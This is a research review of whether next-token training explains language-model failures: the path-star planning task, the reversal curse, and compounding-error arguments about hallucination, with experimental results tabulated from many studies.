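`31 5 | 12 9 | 40 18 | 7 31 | 3 22 | 12 40 | 18 26 | 12 7 | 9 3 / 12 26`

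The model has to answer with the arm that ends at the target, which is 12, 40, 18, 26. The node numbers are random in each example, so memorizing them doesn't help. A person can work backwards, because the only edge into 26 comes from 18, the only edge into 18 comes from 40, and 40 is next to the start. But the model writes its answer from the start node outwards, so it has to trace the whole arm before it writes 40.

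Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher-forcing keeps the model from learning to do this:

1. When the model learns to predict 18, its input already includes the correct previous node, 40. Only one edge starts with 40, so the model can look up that edge and copy its other end.
2. The same lookup predicts 26 from 18, and would predict every later node of a longer arm.
3. The lookup can't predict 40, because three edges start with 12.
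4. The lookup is easy to learn. Once the model has learned it, the later nodes add almost nothing to the loss, and only the first choice still rewards tracing the arms.

They call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

The first choice is hard to learn by itself because it depends on a chain of steps back from the target, and one wrong step usually leads to the wrong node. If the model had to find the right operation for each of four steps among ten candidates, there would be 10<sup>4</sup> = 10,000 possible chains, and the loss would not indicate when a chain was nearly right. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that the search would be much shorter if the model were biased toward repeating a single operation, since there would then be only ten chains to try.

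A model that knows only the lookup picks one of the *D* arms at random and follows it without error:

$$P(\text{correct path}) = \frac{1}{D}\times 1 \times \dots \times 1 = \frac{1}{D}$$

The model makes its mistake at the first step, so this failure is different from small errors compounding gradually. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the model the correct first node, accuracy stayed high even on paths of 40 nodes.

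### Evidence for the shortcut

The researchers tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, an architecture without attention. All three scored about 1/*D* on new graphs of the same shape as those in training, or less on graphs with 20 arms. When given a randomly chosen first node on graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that node's arm to its end 96–100% of the time, whether or not it led to the target. This is what we would expect if they had learned the lookup. Mamba's failure shows that the problem can occur without attention.

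The researchers then changed the training in two ways. In one version, the models had to write the path backwards, from the target to the start. In the other, called teacherless training, they replaced the correct earlier nodes in the input with dummy tokens, which made the lookup impossible. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 Large. Path lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Guessing an arm | Standard training | Reversed path | Teacherless training |
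|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes per path | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes per path | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes per path | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes per path | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Reversing the path removes the need to plan, because the models can predict every node with a lookup. Their success on reversed paths shows that they can learn to trace an arm when they write down each step, but not that they can do so before answering.

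Teacherless training is a better test of the proposed mechanism. It succeeded in five of the 18 combinations of model and graph, four of them with GPT-2 Large. In most of the others, the models couldn't fit the training examples. In a successful run, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests it found the backward solution. Blocking the shortcut can therefore make the first node learnable, but it wasn't enough in most combinations.

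### Changing the input instead of the objective

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) repeated the experiment with small transformers, two million training graphs and five-node paths. Frydenlund ran each setting 11 times from different random starting points and counted a run as successful if the model got at least 95% of the paths right.

| Order of edges | Question | Required answer | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
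|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | After the graph | Path | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffled | After the graph | Reversed path | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled | After the graph | First node only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Arms intact | After the graph | Path | 100% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| Arms intact | Before the graph | Path | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled | Before the graph | Path | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

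The original failure reappeared in every run. It also appeared when the models had to predict only the first node, even though there were no later nodes to look up. Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same with GPT-2 Large and consider it consistent with their account. In their view, the shortcut causes the failure by leaving the first node as the only useful training signal, and a model trained on that node alone also has only that signal. But the result doesn't explain why the first node is so hard to learn from that signal alone.

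The failure depends partly on the input format. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges together and put the question first, ordinary teacher-forcing succeeded in all 44 runs, even though the lookup was still available. These transformers process the input from left to right, so when the question comes last, they must process the graph before they reach the target.

But keeping the arms intact makes the task much easier. The first node of an arm is then always the same number of positions before its last node, so a model can find it by looking back that many positions, without tracing any edges. Frydenlund's result shows that the shortcut doesn't stop a model from learning an easy rule for the first node, but leaves open whether the model can learn to search a shuffled graph.

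Frydenlund also proved that a transformer of this kind can represent a solution for shuffled edges, so the obstacle must be in learning it. One obstacle is overfitting. There are so many possible graphs that the model almost never sees the same one with two different targets, so it can memorize accidental associations. With four intact arms and the question last, adding copies of each graph with a different target raised the success rate from 9% to 91%. With shuffled edges, the same change didn't help these models. But an encoder-decoder model, which can use the whole input when it processes each edge, succeeded in 45% of runs with three arms and two extra copies of each graph. Those runs also used teacher-forcing.

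### Learning from shorter versions of the problem

Ordinary left-to-right transformers can learn the shuffled task too, as Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, later showed. He generated new graphs throughout training, put the question first and used no more labels than the graph had nodes. The standard task remained unlearnable under these conditions, even with only nine nodes. But the models learned small versions of it when he made any one of several further changes, such as:

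- hiding some of the correct earlier nodes or replacing them with random ones
- asking for a path to any node on an arm instead of always to its end
- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees and testing on path-star graphs

Frydenlund thinks these changes work because they break the task into smaller ones. In the graph above, a question could ask for the path from 12 to 40, to 18 or to 26. If the target is 40, the first node is the target itself. If the target is 18, the model has to trace one edge back to find the first node, and if it is 26, two edges. The original task always asks for the longest trace, so the model never practices the shorter ones. When the targets vary, the lookup still works for every node after the first, so the model can learn the task even when the lookup is available.

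Frydenlund also tested whether choosing an arm was the hard part. Before answering, the models had to match the first node of every arm with its last node, which involves no choice between arms. They learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could usually identify the first and last nodes but not match them. He concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing the arms from shuffled edges, not in planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan could reply that tracing an arm before writing anything is the kind of planning they meant.

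None of Frydenlund's changes worked reliably as the length or number of arms increased. Varying the target worked in only 3 of 20 runs when he restored the original conditions, with a fixed set of training graphs, 100 possible labels and the question last.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) report a more surprising success in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They had models memorize one large path-star graph instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. The models learned all the individual edges, in both directions, and the correct first node for 75% of the arms. On the remaining arms, they predicted the first node with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They had no training on the later nodes of a path, and models trained under that condition had failed when the graph was in the prompt.

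While memorizing the edges, the models had given nodes on the same arm similar vectors. A model could find the first node by picking the neighbor of the start whose vector best matched the target's, without tracing every step. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues kept the vectors fixed during training, the models failed, which supports this explanation. Mamba also succeeded at the task. The next-token loss can therefore teach a model to choose the right arm, at least when it has learned a useful representation of the graph.

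### Predicting more than the next token

Other researchers kept the task and changed the objective. In multi-token prediction, the model has several output heads (unrelated to attention heads), and each predicts a token a different distance ahead. For *N* heads, the loss is

$$\mathrm{loss}(x) = -\sum_t \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P_n(x_{t+n} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

With *N* = 1 this is the ordinary next-token loss. The model still sees the correct earlier tokens during training, and it normally generates text with only the first head. In the example, three heads would have to predict 40, 18 and 26 as soon as the model had read the start node. The question already contains 26, and 18 is one step back from it. The extra heads therefore reward partial progress when the model has to choose an arm.

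The extra heads don't always help enough. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) compares multi-token prediction with token-order prediction, which keeps the next-token loss and adds a second loss that trains the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear. With a window of three tokens, the scores after node 12 would be 2 for node 40, 1 for node 18 and 0 for node 26. Softmax turns these scores into target weights, and every other node gets a weight of zero. The model doesn't have to predict the exact position of each token with a separate head.

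| Objective | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Multi-token, two heads | 100% | 59.0% | 19.6% | 0.1% |
| Multi-token, four heads | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Token order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the largest graph, four-head prediction scored no better than guessing an arm, while token-order prediction solved every test case. The four-head model had more parameters (19.6 million, compared with 14.2 million), so it didn't fail because it was smaller. The next-token model scored 0.1%, far below the 20% it would have scored by guessing an arm and following it, so it apparently hadn't learned even the lookup on this graph.

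These comparisons depend heavily on the training conditions. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that two other methods had succeeded on an easier version of the task, with 50 possible labels and new graphs at every training step. They returned to 100 labels and a fixed set of 200,000 graphs. Their method trains a transformer to predict its next internal state as well as the next token. Its accuracy stayed close to 100% on all three graph sizes they tried, the largest with seven arms of seven nodes. Multi-token prediction and the two earlier methods each fell short on at least one size.

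Multi-token, token-order and next-state prediction all keep the next-token loss and still give the model the correct earlier tokens, so that loss doesn't prevent a model from learning the task, though it may not be enough to teach it. Next-token training looks like an INUS condition for this failure. It produces the failure when combined with shuffled edges, paths of one length and targets that always come at the end. Changing the objective or some of the other conditions can remove the failure.

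### Why predicting two tokens can help

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, studied a simplified two-layer transformer on graphs with two arms of three nodes. In one of their examples, the edges are 3 7, 6 0, 7 2 and 3 6. The question gives the target first, as 0 3, and the correct first step is 6. The model can find it in two stages:

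1. In the first layer, certain positions copy the token just before them. The final 3 picks up the target, 0, and the 0 in the edge 6 0 picks up 6.
2. The second layer matches the target with the 0 in that edge and reads off the 6.

With the next-token loss alone, the first layer gets its training signal only through the second, which at first averages over all positions. The token just before the final 3 is the target, which is never the correct first step. Huang and colleagues proved that training therefore begins by moving the first layer's attention away from that token, although the solution depends on attending to it. Two-token prediction adds a head that reads directly from the first layer and has to predict the target. This trains the first layer to look one position back, and the second layer can then learn the matching step.

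The proof covers a very small model with some weights fixed and its two layers trained one after the other. It also depends on the target coming just before the start node in the question, so the input format is part of this explanation too. But Huang and colleagues found the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes.

They also tested binary trees, in which every node on the way to the target branches, so the lookup can't predict the next node. Next-token training stayed at 50% on a two-arm path-star graph no matter how much data or how many parameters they used, but it improved with both on the trees. Multi-token prediction was still better in most settings, which suggests it does more than block the shortcut. But the trees don't isolate the effect of the shortcut, because each later branch also gives the model a shorter version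 of the first choice, the kind of practice Frydenlund found helpful.

### From path-star graphs to large language models

The path-star results are weak evidence about large pretrained models. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested no model larger than GPT-2 Large, released in 2019, and they list this as a limitation. They add that a model might solve the task if its pretraining had included similar problems with the steps written out.

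Changing the objective has improved general language ability much less than performance on path-star graphs. Zuhri and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on ordinary text. Token-order prediction beat next-token prediction on seven of nine benchmarks, but mostly by less than two points. The largest gain was on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 24.3% to 30.9%. Four-token prediction did worse than next-token prediction on seven of the nine. In Teoh and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter models, next-state prediction raised the average benchmark score only from 58.8% to 59.2%.

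The benefit of multi-token prediction can be larger on puzzles that require planning, but it varies widely. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 90, 8, 20 and 50 can make 24 through the steps 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The first step makes sense only as part of the whole plan. Teoh and colleagues found that models often wrote correct equations until the last one, which falsely gave the target as its result. In their experiments, multi-token prediction raised accuracy from 33.1% to as much as 57.3%, but Huang and colleagues found a rise of only 60.3% to 64.9%. On 3-SAT, where the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a set of logical conditions holds, Huang and colleagues reported an increase from 10.4% to 87.5%.

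Models trained only to predict the next token carry some information about later ones. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes linear probes that could predict tokens two or three steps ahead from the middle layers of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. A probe can succeed simply because the next few words are predictable, so the survey overstates this result by treating it as proof that transformers build multi-step plans.

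A model that reasons in writing may not need to plan silently. In Frydenlund's 2025 experiments, models easily learned to write the arm backwards before giving the answer. But when he let them list the arm's nodes in any order, they didn't learn to go backwards, which was the easiest order. Written reasoning can therefore remove the difficulty if training teaches the model which steps to write. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses the same kind of graph to study planning without written steps. It avoids reinforcement learning because that training usually lets models write their reasoning down.

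Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose a similar problem. Suppose a character betrays a friend, and a later chapter reveals that he was a double agent. A model that has the betrayal and the backstory in its input can predict how the conflict ends without learning that the author had to plan the backstory first. They did not test this, and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. Frydenlund doubts that it does, and expects the failure mainly in tasks where a model has to rebuild a graph from shuffled edges.

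## Does next-token training cause the reversal curse?

The path-star failure may be confined to shuffled graphs, but researchers also blame next-token training for the reversal curse, which affects ordinary sentences. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model that learns "A is B" in training often can't answer a question about B whose answer is A.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". They always put the name first in 30 of the facts and the description first in another 30, and wrote 30 paraphrases of each. Further facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, answered as follows:

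| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When tested on the reversed fact, with the description given first, the model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the same set. Larger models and more data didn't help.

The reversal curse affects facts that a model has to recall from training. When Berglund and colleagues instead put the fact in the prompt after three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it at least 96% of the time.

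The evidence from real celebrities is weaker. With ten attempts per question, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it named the child only 33% of the time when given those parents. Berglund and colleagues did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. They also suspected that privacy training made GPT-4 withhold some answers, although Llama base models, which had no such training, showed a similar gap.

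### What the loss rewards

Suppose that A and B are single tokens and that A always comes first. Leaving out the words between them, the next-token loss is

$$\mathrm{loss} = -\log P(A) - \log P(B \mid A)$$

The reverse question depends on *P*(*A* | *B*), which does not appear in the loss. Bayes's rule connects the two:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If a model's probabilities always satisfied this rule, learning one direction would also teach it the other. But the model computes *P*(*A* | *B*) separately, with B in its input, and the loss doesn't penalize violations of the rule. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B.

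This explains why next-token training doesn't guarantee that a model can reverse a fact, but it doesn't show that such training prevents reversal. A model might still learn from other examples that facts can be reversed.

### Changing the objective

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested the explanation with GLM, a model that supports two objectives. One is next-token prediction. The other is blank infilling, in which the model restores a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides. They fine-tuned GLM on the invented celebrities, with names first:

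| Model | Objective | Same order | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM 2B | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM 10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM 10B | Blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |

They also adapted Llama to a similar objective by letting it attend to later words during fine-tuning. Llama's reverse accuracy rose from 0% to about 70%, even though it used ordinary left-to-right attention when answering.

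But neither version helped when the training text put descriptions first and the model had to produce a description from a name. The correct answers became more probable, but the models still rarely gave them. Lv and colleagues suspect that the models had learned in pretraining that one person can fit many descriptions. They call the training objective one of several contributing factors.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, make a stronger claim. A model can predict the tokens of a text in any order, and the rules of probability require the product of its predictions to be the same each time. For two tokens,

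$$P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) = P(x_2)\,P(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

A model has the factorization curse if its predictions violate this equality, for example because it learned the left side well and the right side badly. Kitouni and colleagues regard the reversal curse as an instance of the factorization curse, which they call an inherent failure of next-token prediction.

Kitouni and colleagues try to fix the reversal curse by hiding a randomly chosen share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and training the model to predict the hidden ones from the rest. On invented pairs of keys and values, this gave 100% accuracy in both directions, while next-token training gave 100% forward and 0% backward. Hiding a fixed share of tokens gave about 20% in each direction. They attribute such failures partly to names that are longer than the hidden stretch, so the model never has to predict a whole name.

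The gains were much smaller on real text. On questions about Wikipedia articles, small models trained with variable masking got 7.9% of reverse questions right, compared with 4.3% for next-token training. The models trained with variable masking did slightly worse on forward questions (11%, compared with 14% for next-token training).

### Reversing the text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the next-token loss but trained models on each text twice, once in its normal order and once backwards. The table shows reverse accuracy on invented facts, by name length.

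| Training text | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Normal and word-by-word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Normal and reversal with names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Word-by-word reversal turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the model has to reverse the name again to answer, which gets harder as names get longer.

Reverse training helped modestly when Golovneva and colleagues pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on ordinary text. Accuracy at naming a celebrity when given a parent's name was 0.9% for a standard model and 3.6% for the best version of reverse training, which used the same amount of computation.

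Predicting the next word of a reversed sentence is the same task as predicting the previous word of a normal one, so these results don't show that the data, rather than the objective, causes the reversal curse. Kitouni and colleagues got similar results whether they reversed the tokens or changed the attention mask so that the model read from right to left. "Objective" and "data order" therefore both describe which words a model learns to predict from which others.

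After reverse training with names intact, models could identify a person from six biographical details 99.0% of the time but from a birth date alone 0.0% of the time. The reversed biographies put the name after all the other details, so the models were never trained to predict it from just one. Kitouni and colleagues' variable masking trains models to do this, and it reached 68% on a similar task with fewer people.

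### Why masked diffusion helps

Masked diffusion models train on text with random words hidden, and they generate text by filling in blanks in any order. They suffer less from the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to predict A from B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) consider this explanation incomplete in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, because the blank comes before B in training but after B in the reverse question. The objective doesn't explain why training on one position should help with the other.

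They credit the way a transformer stores and finds information. In a one-layer model, the amount that token B at position *j* adds to the score of A for a blank at position *i* is

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

*Y<sub>A,B</sub>* is how strongly B supports A as an answer, wherever B appears, while the attention weight *α<sub>i,j</sub>* depends on the positions. Training on "(blank) is B" raises *Y<sub>A,B</sub>*. The model uses the same number to answer "B is (blank)", so it also gets better at that question as long as the blank attends to B. Jeon and colleagues proved that when training on one order changes the stored values for B by a small enough step, the loss in the other order also falls.

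They then trained one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital. Given the capital first, the diffusion models recovered the lowercase letter 34–56% of the time, depending on the length of the sequence, while a next-token model never did. Next they kept the diffusion objective and the data and changed only how the model represents position. For sequences of ten tokens, the results were:

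| Position encoding | Same order | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Absolute positions become part of each token's vector, so what the model learns about B depends on where B appeared. RoPE and ALiBi affect only the attention scores. Switching from absolute positions to this kind of encoding, with the rest of the architecture unchanged, raised reverse accuracy from 11.5% to nearly 100%. The 11.5% result also shows that a model can have a severe reversal curse without any next-token training.

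The theory doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", and these tiny models had no such relations to learn. But fine-tuning LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on parent-child statements in one order raised the probability of correct answers in the reverse order, though it remained less than the probability in the original order.

### One two-way fact or two separate entries?

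A model that answers in both directions may still not have connected the two. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two kinds of training that reduce the reversal curse. One was masked prediction with attention in both directions. The other kept left-to-right attention and the next-token loss, but preceded each fact with a partly hidden copy, as in "(blank) is B. A is B.", so the model had to predict A after reading B. They then stopped hiding A, which they call the source entity, in both kinds of training.

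| Facts | Masked prediction | Next token with masked copy | Either one, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that reversal requires training the model to predict the source, though this isn't always enough. With masked prediction on the symbols, only hiding both the source and the target worked reliably.

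They also compared the network's activations just before it answered the forward and the reverse question. The activations were far apart, but some distance is unavoidable because the model is about to output B in one case and A in the other. So the researchers tested whether the step from a fact to its reverse had a recognizable direction. In the next-token models, a linear probe couldn't distinguish this step from the step to an unrelated fact. With masked prediction, the probe mostly confused it with the step to another fact about the same source.

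This suggests that the models store "A is B" and "B is A" as two entries, although a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection. Jeon and colleagues' theory, in which *Y<sub>A,B</sub>* and *Y<sub>B,A</sub>* are separate numbers and random masking trains both, is compatible with this. Their model shares one direction of the fact across word orders. Changing the objective can therefore correct a model's answers without making it store the fact as a single two-way entry.

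### Reversal with the loss unchanged

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved a model's answers to reverse questions without changing the loss or adding reversed facts. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. When trained only on statements like "Alice's husband is Bob", the model could not name Bob's wife. When they added statements such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", it answered about half of the reverse questions correctly.

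The model was trained to predict Alice's name from prompts that already contained it, but never from Bob's name. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments, practice at repeating a source visible in the prompt was not enough, so their requirement may not hold outside the kinds of training they tested. One could object that the added statement is close to the reversed fact, because "Alice's husband" describes Bob. The simpler statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all.

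The accuracy of Ma and colleagues' method also depended on name length, falling from nearly 100% for one-token names to 10% for three-token names. Wang and Sun (2025) found an even sharper contrast in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on many facts in both directions, then tested them on the reverse of other facts they had seen in only one direction. When each person had a single learned vector instead of a name, the models' mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98. This score is 1 if the correct answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. With two-token names, accuracy was 0.0%.

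Wang and Sun suggest that a model represents a person differently when it reads the name than when it produces it, so it doesn't connect the two directions. They also think that learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about others with similar names. Training models to predict the internal representation of a person, instead of the next token of the name, improved reversal, which supports the first idea. But this design relied on the researchers knowing where in the network the representation forms.

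### Separating the objective from the architecture

Most comparisons of training objectives also change attention, because a model that fills in blanks can use the words on both sides of a blank, while a next-token model can use only the words that came before. Kitouni and colleagues reduced this problem by repeating their experiments with the same architecture for every objective, and got consistent results. Coda-Forno and colleagues' masked copies show that a model with left-to-right attention can handle reversal if its training text provides the right practice.

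Next-token training contributes to the reversal curse but isn't sufficient for it, and Jeon and colleagues' results for models with absolute position encodings show that it isn't always necessary. It seems to cause the failure in combination with facts that appear in only one order and names that span several tokens. An experiment to measure how much each contributes would need to vary the training objective, name length and position encoding on the same facts. Existing studies each varied only some of these, in different models.

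## Do attention and left-to-right decoding cause hallucination?

Two popular explanations of hallucination concern how a model produces an answer rather than how the training loss shapes what it learns. The first is that a model decoding left to right can't take back a token, so it may build on its own mistakes. The second is that attention retrieves whatever text looks relevant, whether or not it is true. Experiments support a limited version of each. An early error can lead to more errors, and models with attention are more likely to repeat a falsehood they have just read. But neither explains why models get obscure facts wrong in the first place.

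### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued on Twitter in 2023 that autoregressive language models are "doomed". He let *e* be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the tree of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is 0.01, as in the earlier example, that probability is 0.13 for 200 tokens and about two in a billion for 2,000. LeCun concluded that training can reduce *e* but can't eliminate the problem, and that models would have to stop being autoregressive. According to Brown University (2026), he still considers the language-model approach essentially a dead end.

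The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. The formula also treats every token as equally important. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

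Even if all the assumptions hold, the formula doesn't say how long an answer can be until someone measures *e*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around to find the length at which the success rate falls to *s*:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

For a success rate of 50%, a task can be 69 steps long if the error rate per step, *e*, is 0.01, and 693 steps long if *e* is 0.001. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

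Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then a list of words, and asked them to add up the matching numbers. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could handle 432. If any single mistake made the final sum wrong, GPT-5 would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per word to reach that accuracy.

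Models have also been improving quickly at realistic long tasks. Sinha and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an evaluation group, that the length of the software tasks leading models complete half the time was doubling every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research. Long software tasks need far more than 200 tokens, so a model with an unrecoverable error rate of 0.01 per token would almost never finish one. Errors must therefore be much rarer than that, or most of them must be recoverable.

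Many wrong tokens don't ruin an answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that a single wrong token always ruins an answer that has to match a reference exactly. For most tasks, though, a wrong token ruins the answer only if it commits the model to a meaning from which it can't get back to an acceptable answer.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore give separate error rates to *k* "key" tokens, such as names and logical connectives, and to the rest:

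$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong but never errs on the others. The answer is then correct 82% of the time, whereas LeCun's formula gives 0.004%. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which would prevent exponential decay. But they rely on a finding that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If that share stayed fixed, the number of key tokens would grow as fast as the text. They acknowledge that no one has yet measured the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

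The argument still has defenders. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proves that a model's advantage in telling a right conclusion from a wrong one decays exponentially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that every step loses at least a fixed fraction of the information that separates the two, and it excludes backtracking and outside checks. Liao calls this loss an idealized assumption and does not derive it, so the theorem can't show whether real models recover from their errors.

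### Can a model recover from its own mistakes?

Even a modest ability to recover changes the result. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a system that has gone wrong gets back on track with some probability *r* at each step. After many steps, the chance of being on track settles at

$$\frac{r}{e+r}$$

With *e* at 0.01 and *r* at 0.05, that chance is 0.83 after 200 tokens, compared with 0.13 without recovery.

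The worry that models can't recover from their errors is older than chatbots. Because of exposure bias, the mismatch between training and use described earlier, a model's first errors could leave it continuing text unlike its training data, and its writing would then get steadily worse.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested this with a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. They had it continue either real text or text it had written itself, and compared the quality of the continuations:

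$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{quality after real text}}{\text{quality after the model's own text}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the model's own text made the continuation worse. Using BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with real text, He and colleagues got a ratio of 0.998 after 20 words and 1.001 after 60. When they used real text with its words shuffled as the damaged input, the ratio rose to between 1.06 and 1.10, so the measure could detect damage. The model's own errors did not seem to accumulate. This is evidence about style and fluency more than about truth, since a fluent but false biography could get a good score.

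On tasks with definite answers, earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues asked models to do one addition per turn and edited the chat history to control what share of the earlier totals was wrong. They scored only the latest addition, so an old error didn't by itself make the new answer wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as they added errors to the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

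Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It violates the independence assumption in LeCun's formula, but it doesn't lower the formula's estimate of the chance of a correct answer. The formula counts an answer as wrong after one error, so only the error rate before the first error affects the estimate. Self-conditioning matters when an answer can be partly right or when the model might otherwise have recovered from an error.

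Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition (make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones), even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those totals. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that answered directly. Both kinds of model generate text from left to right, so left-to-right decoding alone doesn't cause self-conditioning.

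Reasoning models can also recover from mistakes in their own reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took 600 math problems that all nine of their models had solved. They interrupted each model's reasoning at one of five points and made a change, such as inserting a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Then they had the model continue eight times and counted it as robust if at least five answers were correct.

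Most models were robust on nearly all problems. When von Recum and colleagues inserted wrong steps up to five times in a row, with reasoning in between, the strongest models still got over 99% right. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the weakest. They also had one model finish another's altered reasoning:

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Finished by the 1.5B model | Finished by QwQ-32B |
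|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | 65.3% | 97.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 67.1% | 99.3% |

Recovery depended much more on which model continued than on which one had written the text so far. It often began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after an inserted change. When the researchers instead paraphrased the reasoning, the share fell to about 7%, and accuracy also fell. But adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, so expressing doubt may not help much by itself. A wrong step also lengthened the reasoning, by 9–32% in eight of the nine models with reported lengths and by 390% in the other.

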